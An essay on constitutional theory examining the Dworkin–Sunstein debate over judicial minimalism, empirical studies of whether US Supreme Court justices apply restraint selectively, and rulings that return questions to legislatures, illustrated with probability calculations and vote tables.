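Dworkin objects that a justice who believes people have a right, but upholds only part of it for strategic reasons, fails those people. They go without the full right for years that no later ruling can return, as interracial couples did while the Court avoided the question of their marriages.

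Vermont is an example of the staged approach. In 1999 its supreme court ruled that same-sex couples must have the benefits of marriage and left the details to the legislature, which created civil unions the next year. In 2009 the legislature opened marriage itself to same-sex couples, overriding the governor's veto. Sunstein could count this as a success, because elected representatives finished what the court had started. Dworkin could answer that the couples had waited almost ten years for a right they had from the beginning. Starting with civil unions also did not prevent a backlash, since several legislators who had supported them lost their seats in 2000.

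In *The Odyssey of Cass Sunstein*, Fleming (2008) argues that Sunstein exaggerated the danger of backlash. Fleming, a law professor who shares much of Dworkin's approach, thinks that an anti-abortion movement would have arisen even without *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the ruling that recognized a constitutional right to abortion, and that the breadth of the opinion had nothing to do with the movement. By comparison, the Court never recognized a constitutional right to welfare, so supporters of welfare worked mostly through legislatures, and they still met a strong backlash.

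The welfare example is good evidence that a backlash doesn't require a court. A court may still make one worse, because opponents of a constitutional ruling cannot vote it out at the next election and may be angrier as a result. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare reactions to similar reforms made by courts and by legislatures.

The argument from delay also applies more narrowly than Dworkin's tone suggests, because it works only against a justice who is convinced that the right exists. Sunstein often has in mind a justice who is not sure.

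### Choosing a narrow ruling

Dworkin argued that a justice who is unsure about the moral question cannot avoid it by ruling narrowly. To decide whether a series of small rulings on abortion would turn out better than one broad ruling, the justice needs a standard for "better". Dworkin thought that setting this standard required first deciding whether women have an unqualified right to an early abortion.

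Sunstein's own defense of minimalism gives Dworkin some support. In "Second-Order Perfectionism", Sunstein writes that the right approach for judges depends on how well a country's institutions work, and that judges should defer where democracy works extremely well. Minimalism suits an imaginary society he calls Smallville, where democracy is good but not great, the original meaning of the constitution is not especially good, and judges do badly when they depart from precedent but very well when they build on it.

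How would a judge know whether the United States is like Smallville? Fleming finds that it takes four judgments:

- what the best account of constitutional rights and institutions is
- whether the Constitution's original meaning matches that account
- how well the democratic process is moving toward it
- whether judges would do better.

Fleming considers these at least as ambitious as anything Dworkin attempted. Sunstein largely concedes the point, writing that minimalism, like deference and every other approach, is a form of perfectionism because its supporters must argue that it would make the Constitution as good as possible.

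Sunstein can still reply that minimalism is a second-order strategy, which a judge may justify once and then follow without developing a new theory of liberty for each case. This reply has some force, but the judge will have to reconsider the strategy whenever a case looks unlike the ones that justified it.

Dworkin also asked for more than his argument can support. A judge can choose between a broad and a narrow ruling without first deciding whether the right exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broad ruling does 10 units of good if the right exists and 10 units of harm if it does not, while a narrow ruling does 4 units of good or 1 unit of harm. If *p* is the probability that the right exists, the expected values are

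broad ruling: 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

narrow ruling: 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1.

The two are equal when *p* is 0.6. A judge who is 55% sure that the right exists should rule narrowly, and a judge who is 70% sure should rule broadly. Neither has reached a final view about the right, but both must compare the harm of denying a real right with the harm of enforcing a false one, and that comparison is a moral judgment. If denying a real right were much worse than the example assumes, even a judge who was only 55% sure might have to rule broadly. So a narrow ruling needs substantive reasons, though they may be less demanding than Dworkin thought.

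Fleming also complains that a minimalist judge may lack candor. He imagines a judge who strikes down a prosecution for gay sex on the ground that such prosecutions are too rare for people to know what to expect. Her real reason is that public opinion is moving in the right direction and a bold ruling might disrupt this. Fleming concludes that her minimalism lies in how she presents herself to the public. Dworkin's tolerance for incomplete exposition does not obviously cover her, since the reason she gives isn't her real one. Gunther had made a similar charge against Bickel. A minimalist can avoid the charge by stating the strategic reason openly, but that may defeat the strategy.

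### Majorities and moral questions

Perhaps judges should doubt their own moral views when generations of citizens have thought otherwise. Sunstein considered supporting this idea with a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose that an odd number of people, *n*, answer a yes-or-no question, and that each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of

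C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. The table shows how quickly the size of the group comes to matter.

| Chance that each person is right | Majority of 9 is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
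| 40% | 27% | 2% | under 0.1% |

If the top row describes moral questions, nine justices should be very reluctant to overrule a long tradition. Sunstein acknowledged that the theorem fails where a majority is prejudiced or people merely follow one another, so he did not use it to defend racial or sexual discrimination. Dworkin says Sunstein was tempted to apply it to guns, abortion and assisted suicide.

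Dworkin asked what reason we have to think the top row applies. We have a good reason when witnesses report the color of a getaway car, because they saw the car. But he found nothing in the way people form moral convictions that makes them more likely than not to be right about controversial questions, and he thought history gave little evidence that they are.

This is a convincing objection to using the theorem, but it doesn't favor judges. If we have no idea whether people tend to be right about morality, the middle row is the natural assumption, and then a majority's opinion is no evidence for either side, even if it is a majority of nine justices. Dworkin asked what group would be better equipped than the justices to identify constitutional rights. That is a fair question to put to Sunstein, but it doesn't show that the justices are well equipped. Dworkin could say that judges do better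 because they have to hear both sides and give reasons. That is a plausible claim about how judges perform, but he offers no evidence for it in the review.

The theorem also requires independent judgments, but most people inherit their constitutional traditions, even where there is no obvious prejudice. If 1,000 people adopt one person's opinion without examining it, they add nothing to the evidence. A long tradition is therefore strongest as evidence where people had a real chance to reject it.

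### Whether shallow opinions hide mistakes

Sunstein's other reason for modesty, which doesn't depend on the theorem, was that shallow opinions are less prone to error. Dworkin argued in The New York Review of Books that such opinions can hide errors, because a judge who never states a general principle doesn't have to notice where it leads.

Dworkin's most glaring example is *Bush v. Gore* (2000), in which the Supreme Court ended a recount of Florida's votes for president. The majority objected that counties were judging unclear ballots by different standards, but said its reasoning was limited to the circumstances of the case. A general rule against treating ballots unequally might also have condemned the use of more and less reliable voting machines in different counties. Because the majority announced no general rule, it did not have to address that problem.

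He also reinterpreted *Lochner*, which minimalists cite as a warning against judges with grand theories. Justice Holmes encouraged that reading by mentioning Herbert Spencer, a Victorian champion of free markets, in his dissent, but Dworkin thought Holmes was "just showing off". Justice Peckham, writing for the majority, accepted that states may limit liberty for the general welfare, dismissed an earlier case about miners as different, and then asserted without argument that bakers' hours had no effect on the public. He never said which liberties the Constitution protects or why. If he had tried, he would have had to explain why the Court had allowed states to regulate interest rates, lotteries and work on Sundays. The theoretically ambitious opinions were the dissents, especially Justice John Marshall Harlan's, which set out a division of power between courts and legislatures much like the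 one the Court later adopted.

Dworkin's examples show that a shallow opinion can be disastrous, but not that a deeper one is safer. In *Dred Scott*, Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote at great length about who belonged to the American people, and the decision would have done less damage if he had attempted less. Peckham might not have changed his mind if he had tried to state a principle, because he might have found a bad one.

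Dworkin's examples also mix narrowness with shallowness. He criticizes only the shallowness of the Court's 1976 decision striking down limits on candidates' campaign spending. The decision was sweeping but, Dworkin says, rested on very little theory, and he thinks a closer look at why political speech deserves protection might have shown that spending limits serve democracy. His criticism of *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) concerns narrowness. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion recognized constitutional rights for detained "enemy combatants" who were American citizens, and the Court did not extend such rights to the foreigners at Guantánamo until 2008. O'Connor never said that foreigners had no rights, so the ruling did not divide people arbitrarily as the abortion statute in *Law's Empire* did. Still, foreign detainees remained in cells while the question was open. But O'Connor wrote for only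 four of the nine justices, and Dworkin accepts that a court may have to rule narrowly when no broader statement would win a majority.

In "Beyond Judicial Minimalism" (2008), Sunstein accepted that minimalism has several limits. A court that leaves a question open passes it to lower courts, officials and ordinary people, who can also get it wrong. If hundreds of similar disputes are coming, many small rulings may cost more and produce more mistakes than one rule. People who need to plan may be better off with a clear rule than with a series of careful exceptions. A broad ruling can sometimes help democracy. These concessions leave minimalism most attractive where judges know little about a subject and few people depend on a quick, clear answer.

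Dworkin conceded in return that judges often have good reasons to limit what they decide, such as when the lawyers have argued only a narrow point. He opposed the habit of always deciding as little as possible. By 2009, the two disagreed less about whether narrow rulings are ever right than about which side should have to justify itself.

Dworkin also thought that the habit weakened the Supreme Court's authority. He believed that the justices' moral authority depends on the reasons they give, because they cannot claim to represent the voters. He accused Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito of overruling precedents "by stealth" in opinions whose shallowness disguised how much they changed. If he was right, an opinion written in a minimalist style can have radical results, and readers cannot tell from its modest tone how much of the existing law has survived.

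### Sunstein's minimalism and his attack on neutrality

Sunstein's defense of minimalism is in tension with his earlier attack on status quo neutrality in *The Partial Constitution*. A minimalist judge builds modestly on precedent, and so favors existing decisions over new ideas. Fleming describes the change in Sunstein's views as an "incredible shrinking constitutional theory" and regrets that an ambitious account of democracy gave way to something close to majority rule.

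One can reconcile the two positions by separating what the Constitution requires from what courts should enforce. Sunstein already relied on this distinction in 1993, when he left most of the correction of unjust arrangements to legislatures. Fleming accepts that the two positions are consistent, but complains that Sunstein's later books seem to read the Constitution itself as requiring less.

Sunstein also distinguishes two kinds of minimalist. A Burkean minimalist, named after the conservative thinker Edmund Burke, trusts long traditions because they may contain wisdom that critics miss. A rationalist minimalist asks whether a tradition rests on good sense or on prejudice. Sunstein prefers the rationalist version, which is much easier to reconcile with his attack on neutrality but harder to practice without the kind of moral judgment Dworkin recommended.

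Minimalists recommend small steps partly because a small mistake does less harm than a large one. But a step is small only relative to existing law. Staying close to precedent will probably prevent serious mistakes if the precedents are sound, but it is itself a serious mistake if they are badly wrong, as the precedents on segregated schools were. Sunstein's argument about baselines gives no reason to assume that existing law is a safe place to start, so even a rationalist minimalist who accepts it has to defend the precedents before relying on them.

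### When integrity calls for restraint

Dworkin showed that a judge who holds back needs substantive reasons, but he did not show that no judge has them. *Law's Empire* condemns activism as well as passivism. Dworkin used "activism" to mean judges imposing their own view of justice while ignoring the Constitution's text, its history and earlier decisions. Integrity requires an interpretation to fit those materials, so judges who follow it will sometimes have to uphold a law that they consider unjust.

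Dworkin's argument does not imply that restraint always favors the status quo. He thought a better theory of liberty would have led the judges in *Lochner* to defer and let New York's reform stand.

Brink, in the American Philosophical Association newsletter, adds that if judges enforced radically mistaken views of people's rights often enough, we might prefer them to show restraint by staying closer to common ground or leaving more to elected officials. He lists some safeguards against this: the Senate has to approve federal judges, new judges gradually replace old ones, and the most important courts decide in groups, so each member must face rival arguments. He admits that these safeguards do not rule out bad periods, and that whether restraint would be better is partly an empirical question.

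A judge could give the kind of reason Dworkin asked for either to defer to Mississippi and uphold its voting ban or to strike the ban down. The Fourteenth Amendment mentions in passing that states may take the vote away for "participation in rebellion, or other crime", and in *Richardson v. Ramirez* (1974) the Supreme Court relied on those words to let California bar people who had finished their sentences from voting. A judge could conclude that any interpretation that makes Mississippi's ban unconstitutional fits this text and precedent too poorly. Another could answer that the Eighth Amendment forbids cruel and unusual punishments of every kind, and that a lifelong penalty for forging a check is out of proportion to the crime.

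## Whether judges invoke restraint selectively

Restraint does not consistently favor one political side if judges uphold laws they dislike as readily as laws they favor. Critics suspect that judges more readily uphold the laws they favor, and that they praise restraint mainly when it gives them the result they want. Researchers have tested this by counting votes on the US Supreme Court. The critics are largely right about most justices appointed since the 1950s, but this finding needs careful interpretation.

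### How to measure restraint

Epstein and Martin (2012), in *Is the Roberts Court Especially Activist?*, explain why the usual tallies of how often justices vote to strike down laws are misleading. Many of them include only cases in which the Court struck down a law, and count how often each justice was in the majority. A justice who always votes with the majority will look aggressive by this count, even though that justice also votes to uphold every law the Court upholds.

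Even a complete count of the laws a judge upholds and strikes down is not enough to measure restraint, because upholding a law one likes takes no restraint. In a hypothetical example, two politically liberal judges each review the same 100 laws, 80 liberal and 20 conservative.

| | Liberal laws struck down | Conservative laws struck down | All laws struck down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Adams | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 10 of 100 |
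| Judge Baker | 0 of 80 (0%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 100 |

The totals are the same, but only Adams treats both kinds of law alike. Baker seems restrained because most of the laws happened to suit Baker's politics. If the next hundred laws were 80 conservative and 20 liberal, and both judges struck down each kind at the same rate as before, Adams would again strike down 10 and Baker would strike down 40.

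Epstein and Landes (2012), in *Was There Ever Such a Thing as Judicial Self-Restraint?*, call Justice Frank Murphy, who joined the Court in 1940, an "opportunistic" restraintist. He voted to strike down only 23% of the 84 federal laws he reviewed, but 65 of the 84 were liberal. He voted to strike down 11% of the liberal laws and 63% of the conservative ones.

This method measures deference. Judges' votes on who may sue can be used to measure another form of restraint, declining to decide cases. Neither method measures minimalism, because a narrow ruling against a law and a sweeping one both count as votes to strike it down.

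### Conservative rhetoric and conservative votes

From the 1950s on, American conservatives accused liberal judges of activism and presented restraint as their own philosophy. In *The Rhetoric of Restraint and the Ideology of Activism*, Lindquist, Smith and Cross (2007) checked these claims against Supreme Court justices' votes from 1986 to 2004, including 2,465 votes on whether statutes were constitutional and 2,114 on federal agency decisions.

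The raw percentages give the conservatives some support. Chief Justice Rehnquist voted to strike down 28% of the statutes he reviewed, while the liberal Justice Brennan voted to strike down 62%. But among the justices in between, conservatives and liberals had similar rates. Justices Scalia and Thomas voted to strike down 42% and 44% of statutes, and the liberal Justices Breyer and Ginsburg 44% and 47%.

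Lindquist and colleagues then estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. More conservative justices were less likely to strike down state laws but more likely to strike down federal ones. Conservative justices also deferred more to agencies under the president's direct control than to independent commissions. They may have sincerely believed that the Constitution leaves the states and the president a great deal of freedom. That view is respectable, but it is not a general commitment to restraint, because it does not extend the same deference to Congress, which is also elected.

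Justices' votes depended more on whether a law was liberal or conservative than on who had made it. A justice with Scalia's politics had an estimated 33% chance of voting to strike down a liberal state law and a 12% chance of voting to strike down a conservative one. Respect for the states cannot explain that gap, since states had passed both laws. Liberal justices were similarly selective with executive agencies. A justice with John Paul Stevens's politics had a 55% chance of voting against a conservative agency decision and a 26% chance of voting against a liberal one.

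### Whether restraint ever existed

Judge Richard Posner suggested that judicial self-restraint once existed and then died out. To test this, Epstein and Landes examined 647 Supreme Court cases on the constitutionality of federal laws from the 1937 through 2009 terms. The Court struck down only 5 of the 174 laws it reviewed up to 1952, but 24% of those it reviewed from 1953 on. Most of the justices in the earlier period were Democratic appointees, yet the Court upheld 54 of the 59 conservative laws it reviewed in those years, which suggests that the justices were not simply upholding laws they agreed with.

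The table gives some of the individual records, as the share of federal laws that each justice voted to strike down.

| Justice | Appointed by | Conservative laws | Liberal laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley Reed | Roosevelt | 11% | 6% |
| Felix Frankfurter | Roosevelt | 27% | 18% |
| Robert Jackson | Roosevelt | 41% | 35% |
| William Brennan | Eisenhower | 68% | 7% |
| Byron White | Kennedy | 22% | 11% |
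| William Rehnquist | Nixon | 13% | 44% |
| Clarence Thomas | George H. W. Bush | 25% | 66% |
| Ruth Bader Ginsburg | Clinton | 54% | 11% |

Reed comes close to Judge Adams. Jackson was not especially restrained, but he was nearly as hard on liberal laws as on conservative ones. Frankfurter said in the flag-salute cases that his own politics were irrelevant to his vote, and his record on 196 federal laws is consistent with that. (Some political scientists have long thought his restraint was a pretense, and point to his votes on the regulation of business.)

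Of the eighteen justices appointed before Eisenhower's presidency, thirteen showed no statistically significant difference in how they voted on liberal and conservative laws. The same was true of only seven of the twenty-four later justices. These counts somewhat exaggerate a real contrast, because several of the early justices cast few votes in the period, and even a large bias can fail to reach statistical significance in a small sample. When Epstein and Landes included only justices with at least fifty votes and controlled for other factors, ideology mattered for five of the twelve early justices and twelve of the eighteen later ones.

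Epstein and Martin also included state and local laws, studying 842 cases from 1969 to 2009. By their estimate, the most liberal justices had an 81% chance of voting against a conservative law and a 20% chance of voting against a liberal one. For the most conservative justices, the figures were 31% and 52%. Ideology had a significant effect on the votes of sixteen of the nineteen justices they examined individually. They had set out to assess the early Roberts Court and found it no worse in this respect than its two predecessors.

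Justices do not always vote for their own political side. Between 30% and 40% of the Court's decisions from 1937 to 2009 were unanimous, which would be very unlikely if they did. Epstein and Landes think that justices follow their ideology when they care enough about the outcome. Those are also the cases in which people most want judges to be restrained.

### Who may sue

Conservative judges traditionally wanted strict rules on standing (the injury a person needs to sue), while liberal judges wanted generous ones. Both could defend their position as a view about the proper role of courts.

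In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled for a Colorado designer who did not want to make wedding websites for same-sex couples. Colorado had taken no action against her, and many commentators on the left called the case fake. In *Does the Discourse on 303 Creative Portend a Standing Realignment?*, Re thought their legal objection was wrong but noted that it came from the side that had long favored broad access to the courts. He suggested that the two sides might be about to switch positions on that question.

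*The Standing Realignment* (Paz-Priel and Re, 2026) examined Supreme Court justices' votes on standing over fifteen terms and found a stark change around the 2020 term, when conservatives gained a sixth seat. Before then, liberal justices had strongly favored standing in disputed cases and conservatives had opposed it. Afterward, conservatives voted for standing far more often and liberals became more cautious.

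New justices account for some of this change, and new plaintiffs may account for more. From January 2021, conservative states had a Democratic president to sue, so a justice who always favored conservative plaintiffs would have found standing more often without changing their approach. Such a justice would not have been applying a neutral rule about the role of courts in either period.

Individual justices' records on standing can be lopsided. According to a table by the lawyer Adam Unikowsky covering 2013 to 2023, Justice Alito found standing for all six conservative litigants and none of the ten progressive ones. Justice Sotomayor found it for all twelve progressive litigants and three of the six conservative ones.

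Gentithes's *Activist Judicial Restraints* examines a larger set of 58 cases on standing and related rules, from Roberts's appointment in 2005 until the fall of 2025. The Court reversed a liberal ruling from a lower court in 53% of these cases and a conservative ruling in only 17%. Most of that gap arises because the lower court had ruled for the liberal side in 42 of the 58 cases. The justices reversed 31 of those 42 rulings (74%) and 10 of the 16 conservative ones (63%). With so few cases, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

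The same problem affects his figures for individual justices. Of Ginsburg's votes to let a case go ahead, 73% favored the liberal side, but the tables imply that liberals were asking to be heard in about 33 of her 44 cases. She voted to let roughly 19 of those 33 go ahead, and 7 of the 11 in which conservatives were asking, so she was slightly more generous to conservatives. Alito voted to hear about 13 of 16 conservatives and 4 of 42 liberals. These counts are approximate because the tables imply slightly different totals for justices who heard the same cases. The charge of selective restraint is therefore very strong against Alito and weak against Ginsburg.

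Gentithes combines twenty years of votes, so his totals cannot show the reversal after 2020. Justice Jackson, a liberal who joined the Court in 2022, voted to let only one of seven litigants into court. Her votes fit the reversal but are too few to prove much.

### Emergency orders and presidents

Votes on emergency requests divide along similar lines. In recent years Republican appointees have been about twice as likely to vote for an applicant taking a conservative position as for one taking a liberal position, and Democratic appointees have favored liberal positions at least as strongly. This is weaker evidence of selective restraint than the votes on standing, because a vote on a stay properly depends in part on who is likely to win the case.

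Some critics rely on pairs of cases instead. In 2022, Alito joined the Court's majority in letting Alabama hold that year's elections under a congressional map that two district courts had found unlawful. In 2026, he defended moving quickly against Louisiana's map, arguing that voters would otherwise have to use a map that a court had held unconstitutional. Vladeck finds the inconsistency galling in *226. Two More Data Points for the Inconsistent Court*. Alito could answer that he thought Alabama's map was lawful, and he dissented when the Court ruled against it in 2023. That makes his votes consistent, but it also means he relied on his view of the maps rather than on a rule about leaving elections alone.

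The second Trump administration has won most of its emergency requests, as Yaradi notes. Partisanship is one possible explanation. Vladeck offers another in *231. The Death of Purcell's "Principle"*, where he argues that the justices' main aim in the 2024 term was to protect their own supremacy over Congress and the lower courts.

Feldman's *How deferential is the Roberts court to presidential power?* gives a different impression of the Court's ordinary cases, based on the justices' votes when the United States was a party. Under Roberts, the justices supported the government 49% of the time through the 2024 term, compared with 63% under Rehnquist and 64% under Warren Burger. Every justice who had served under presidents of both parties supported the government more often under Republicans. Justice Kagan, a Democratic appointee, had one of the largest gaps. Partisan loyalty can hardly explain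 her record, so the two parties' administrations must have brought or defended different kinds of cases.

### Three difficulties

Kagan's record illustrates the first general difficulty, which is that cases don't reach the Court at random. The justices choose most of their docket, and people who want to challenge a law may wait for a friendly majority. Between 1969 and 2009 the Court reviewed nearly three times as many conservative laws as liberal ones, according to Epstein and Martin, so liberal justices had more chances to look like activists.

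The early justices may also have seemed restrained because the law then obliged the Court to hear many appeals, including weak ones. But Epstein and Landes found that justices were, if anything, less likely to strike down a law in cases the Court had chosen to hear. The choice of cases also cannot explain why justices who reviewed mostly the same laws voted in opposite directions, as Thomas and Ginsburg did during their 27 years together on the Court.

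A second difficulty is deciding which laws are liberal. Researchers usually infer this from the Court's ruling, classifying a law as conservative if striking it down counts as a liberal decision. That works for a law that discriminates against gay people, but a law that lengthens prison sentences for gun crimes could count as either. Deciding which side a litigant is on raises similar problems. In Unikowsky's count, Chief Justice Roberts turned away five of six conservative litigants, while the tables in Gentithes imply that he let in nearly half of them, so a justice's reputation can depend on how researchers choose and label cases.

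The most common measure of the justices' politics is based on their votes, so using it to predict their votes is circular. Epstein and Landes, as well as Epstein and Martin, therefore repeated their analyses with other measures, such as one based on newspaper editorials written before each justice was confirmed, and got similar results.

The third and most serious difficulty is that some laws really are unconstitutional, and these may not be evenly divided between left and right. Epstein and Landes estimate that even a justice in the exact middle of the political range would vote to strike down 33% of conservative federal laws and 18% of liberal ones, so equal percentages are the wrong standard for an impartial judge. Against their estimate, Frankfurter's 27% and 18% look better, but Brennan's 68% and 7% still look extreme.

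Differences in the laws' validity would push every justice in the same direction. They cannot explain why Brennan voted mostly against conservative laws and Thomas mostly against liberal ones, unless one of them was badly wrong about the Constitution, as each would have said of the other. A judge who follows Dworkin's advice and enforces the best interpretation of the Constitution will probably have a lopsided record, because people's views about rights tend to match their politics. So the votes can show that a judge does not defer as Thayer advised, but not whether that judge is a hypocrite or sincerely believes in a different theory.

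### Why the two sides changed places

The history of the debate gives more reason to suspect that judges invoke restraint selectively. *Why Liberals and Conservatives Flipped on Judicial Restraint*, by the law professor Jack Balkin, argues that the two sides in America have exchanged positions on restraint twice in little more than a century. In the early 1900s, conservatives relied on judges to protect property from regulation, and progressives wanted judges to hold back. By midcentury, liberals were defending strong courts and conservatives were calling for restraint. By the first decade of this century, they had begun to switch back.

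Balkin attributes the changes mainly to who appoints the judges. Republican presidents made every appointment to the Supreme Court between 1969 and 1992. As a party fills the courts, its lawyers gradually speak more favorably of judges who strike down laws. Which side looks activist also depends on the mix of cases. Balkin observes that liberals would look like the activists if the Court heard only cases about abortion and gay rights, and conservatives would if it heard only cases about campaign finance, advertising and the powers of the states.

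Re (2025), in *Legal Realignment*, proposes a similar rule, that legal movements favor discretion when in power and constraint when out of it. The clearest example concerns *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that required judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Justice Scalia, a conservative, was its leading champion, but in 2024 all six conservative justices voted to overrule it and the three liberals dissented. Re contrasts this with the opponents of *Roe v. Wade*, who campaigned for decades until they won and did not change their legal view when they gained power.

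A movement can reverse its position without any of its members being dishonest. Balkin thinks the changes are largely generational, because older lawyers remember why they distrusted judges and younger ones have no such memories. Politicians are less careful and often change their arguments from one case to the next. Scalia partly changed his mind about *Chevron* before his death, so not everyone who gave up the doctrine did so because conservatives had won the Court.

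### What a selective judge's vote reveals

Consistent deference favors whoever already has the power to decide, but a judge who defers selectively favors the arrangements he or she likes, whether or not they are the status quo. Such a judge cannot fairly claim to be choosing only who should decide, because whether the judge defers depends on what was decided.

It also makes the endorsement claim more plausible. Suppose Reed and Brennan each uphold a federal law, and all we know is that each favored liberal laws and that the law was equally likely to be liberal or conservative. Reed upheld 94% of liberal laws and 89% of conservative ones, so the chance that the law was one he favored is

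0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 0.89) = 0.51.

Brennan upheld 93% of liberal laws and 32% of conservative ones, so for him the chance is

0.93 ÷ (0.93 + 0.32) = 0.74.

Reed's vote to uphold a law is almost no evidence of whether he liked it. Brennan's vote is fair evidence that he did, so it can be reasonable to guess that a judge with a record like Brennan's endorses the laws he votes to uphold.

### Insincere judges, weak constraints and bad principles

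People draw three conclusions from the evidence that judges invoke restraint selectively. One is that some judges are insincere when they appeal to it. The evidence makes this likely, especially for judges who invoke restraint in some cases but not in others that differ mainly in who benefits. But it seldom proves that a particular judge is insincere, because people can be biased without knowing it. Gentithes allows for this when he writes that the justices may not be acting intentionally.

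The evidence is better for another conclusion, that restraint does not constrain judges, because it requires no guesses about motives. If restraint bound the justices, we would expect it to make them uphold many laws they disliked, but it has had little visible effect of that kind on most recent justices. Reed and White are exceptions, so the principle can influence a judge who takes it seriously. But nothing forces a judge to do so, and under Thayer's rule the judge still decides when a law is plainly unconstitutional.

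Critics also conclude that restraint is a bad principle, but evidence that judges apply it selectively does very little to support that conclusion. Widespread cheating on a tax reveals something about the cheaters and about enforcement, but it doesn't show that the tax is unjust. Likewise, if judges should leave most contested questions to elected officials, a judge who does so only when it suits has failed to follow a good principle. Gentithes himself considers evenhanded restraint valuable and wants the justices to stop abusing the principle.

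The critic has a better argument if restraint is a strategy to be judged by its results. A rule that judges will always apply selectively may do more harm than no rule, because it lets them present political choices as modesty. But the critic has to show that judges can't apply restraint more consistently and that some other principle would work better with the same judges. The early justices are evidence against the first point, since several of them seem to have applied restraint consistently. The second is doubtful because the same votes that make restraint look selective make intervention look selective too. Thomas's 25% and 66% count as much against the idea that judges strike down laws on principle as against the idea that they uphold them on principle. Originalism, the theory that judges should follow the Constitution's original meaning, has also been used selectively. Balkin points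 out that conservatives first used it to argue for restraint and later to justify striking down laws.

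## Restraint that hands the decision to someone else

Critics of restraint usually assume that when a judge declines to decide, the existing arrangement stays in place. Defenders can reply that restraint may instead pass the decision to someone else. If a legislature then decides the question, the legislators are responsible for the result, whether they keep the old arrangement or replace it. This is the best reply to the critics because it challenges both the claim that restraint preserves the status quo and the claim that the judge is responsible for the outcome, but it works only if someone does take up the question.

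### Minimalism that promotes democracy

Sunstein built a theory around this idea in *One Case at a Time* (1999). A narrow ruling leaves legislators and citizens room to keep debating, and some rulings push them to do so. He calls this approach "democracy-promoting minimalism", a phrase quoted in *The Age of Mixed Results*, The New Republic's review of the book. This approach differs from deference because Sunstein wants judges to strike down some laws and regards consistent majority rule as "itself a form of maximalism".

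Devins (1999), in *The Democracy-Forcing Constitution*, contrasts Sunstein's approach, which concerns how the Supreme Court should resolve a dispute, with Bickel's passive virtues, which concern when it should. In affirmative action cases, for example, the justices struck down some programs in opinions tied closely to the facts, so neither side could predict the next ruling and both had a reason to keep arguing in public. Sunstein praised the justices for this even though he thought such programs constitutional. Devins finds that remarkable, because a justice who followed Sunstein's advice might strike down a lawful program to prompt public debate.

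It is also unclear whether the conversation actually happens. The New Republic criticizes Sunstein for offering no evidence that legislators respond differently to shallow opinions and deep ones. Hardly anyone reads the opinions, and one that gives few reasons leaves people little to debate except how the justices will vote next. In the 1990s, after several unclear rulings on race and voting districts, mapmakers had to guess what Justice O'Connor would accept. This is a good objection to shallow opinions, but in a narrow opinion a court can still state plainly what is wrong with a law and leave the rest to the legislature.

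### Rulings that force a fresh decision

Judges can hand a decision back to legislators by striking down a vague law. In 1992 Chicago made it a crime to disobey a police order to move on. Officers could give the order to anyone standing around with a suspected gang member "with no apparent purpose". Over three years the police gave more than 89,000 such orders and made more than 42,000 arrests. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because it gave the police too little guidance. O'Connor suggested that the city could instead target people who were trying to intimidate others or control territory, and the city council passed an ordinance along those lines in 2000. The ruling made the council specify what it wanted to forbid without settling how far a city may go against gangs.

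A court can also suspend its own ruling, declaring a law unconstitutional but leaving it in force for a fixed time so that lawmakers can replace it. In *Minister of Home Affairs v. Fourie*, on December 1, 2005, South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the country's marriage law violated the constitution by excluding same-sex couples. It gave Parliament twelve months to fix this. If Parliament missed the deadline, the words "or spouse" would automatically be added to the marriage vow in the statute, opening marriage to these couples. After public hearings, many of them hostile, the National Assembly passed the Civil Union Act by 230 votes to 41. It took effect on November 30, 2006, one day before the deadline.

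The judges in *Fourie* showed restraint only about the remedy. They let Parliament choose the form of the new law, but Parliament could not go on excluding same-sex couples. A critic of restraint can fairly say that leaving this choice to Parliament worked because the judges had already decided the main question.

### When a handover is real

Telling people to take a question elsewhere is a real handover only if certain conditions hold:

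- A body exists that can receive the question.
- It has the legal power to answer.
- It is likely to do so within a reasonable time.
- It does not itself gain from leaving things as they are.
- It hears the people affected.

A little algebra shows why the likelihood of action matters so much. Let *q* be the chance that a legislature acts on a disputed law within ten years, and *r* the chance that it chooses to end the law if it acts. If a court upholds the law, the chance that the law is gone after ten years is *qr*. Now suppose that the court strikes the law down on a ground that lets the legislature pass it again in clearer words. The chance that the law is gone is then 1 − *q*(1 − *r*). The difference between the two is

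1 − *q*(1 − *r*) − *qr* = 1 − *q*.

If *q* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.6, the law has a 12% chance of being gone after the court upholds it and a 92% chance after the court strikes it down, although the legislators' opinions are the same in both cases. If the legislature is certain to act, both figures are 60% and the court really has handed over the decision. With a legislature that rarely acts, the court has mostly made the decision itself by choosing what happens in the meantime. (The calculation assumes that *q* is the same either way. In practice a majority that has just lost a law it wants will probably act faster, as Chicago's council did.)

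People also have to live with the old arrangement while the new decision-maker deliberates. Haun would count the slowness as a merit, because legislation that develops gradually has the consent of the people it governs, but that is little comfort to those who are waiting. Marié Fourie and Cecelia Bonthuys won their case and still could not marry for another year. Justice Kate O'Regan, dissenting in part, would have let them marry at once, since Parliament could have changed the law later.

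Canada's Supreme Court found a partial solution. In *Carter v. Canada* (2015), it held the ban on assisted dying unconstitutional and gave Parliament a year to respond. When the government asked for more time, the judges allowed four more months but let people who wanted help to die ask a court for permission in the meantime, so those least able to wait had another way to seek relief.

### Limits that Congress can undo

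American federal courts sometimes decline cases that Congress and the Constitution allow them to hear. For example, they usually turn away someone who sues over another person's rights. Lawyers call these self-imposed limits prudential.

Critics call such limits undemocratic, even though they look modest. The law professor Martin Redish argued in 1984 that a judge who refuses a case Congress has authorized is in effect striking down part of a statute. In a 2014 case about printer cartridges, Justice Scalia similarly wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that a court cannot limit a right to sue that Congress has created "merely because 'prudence' dictates."

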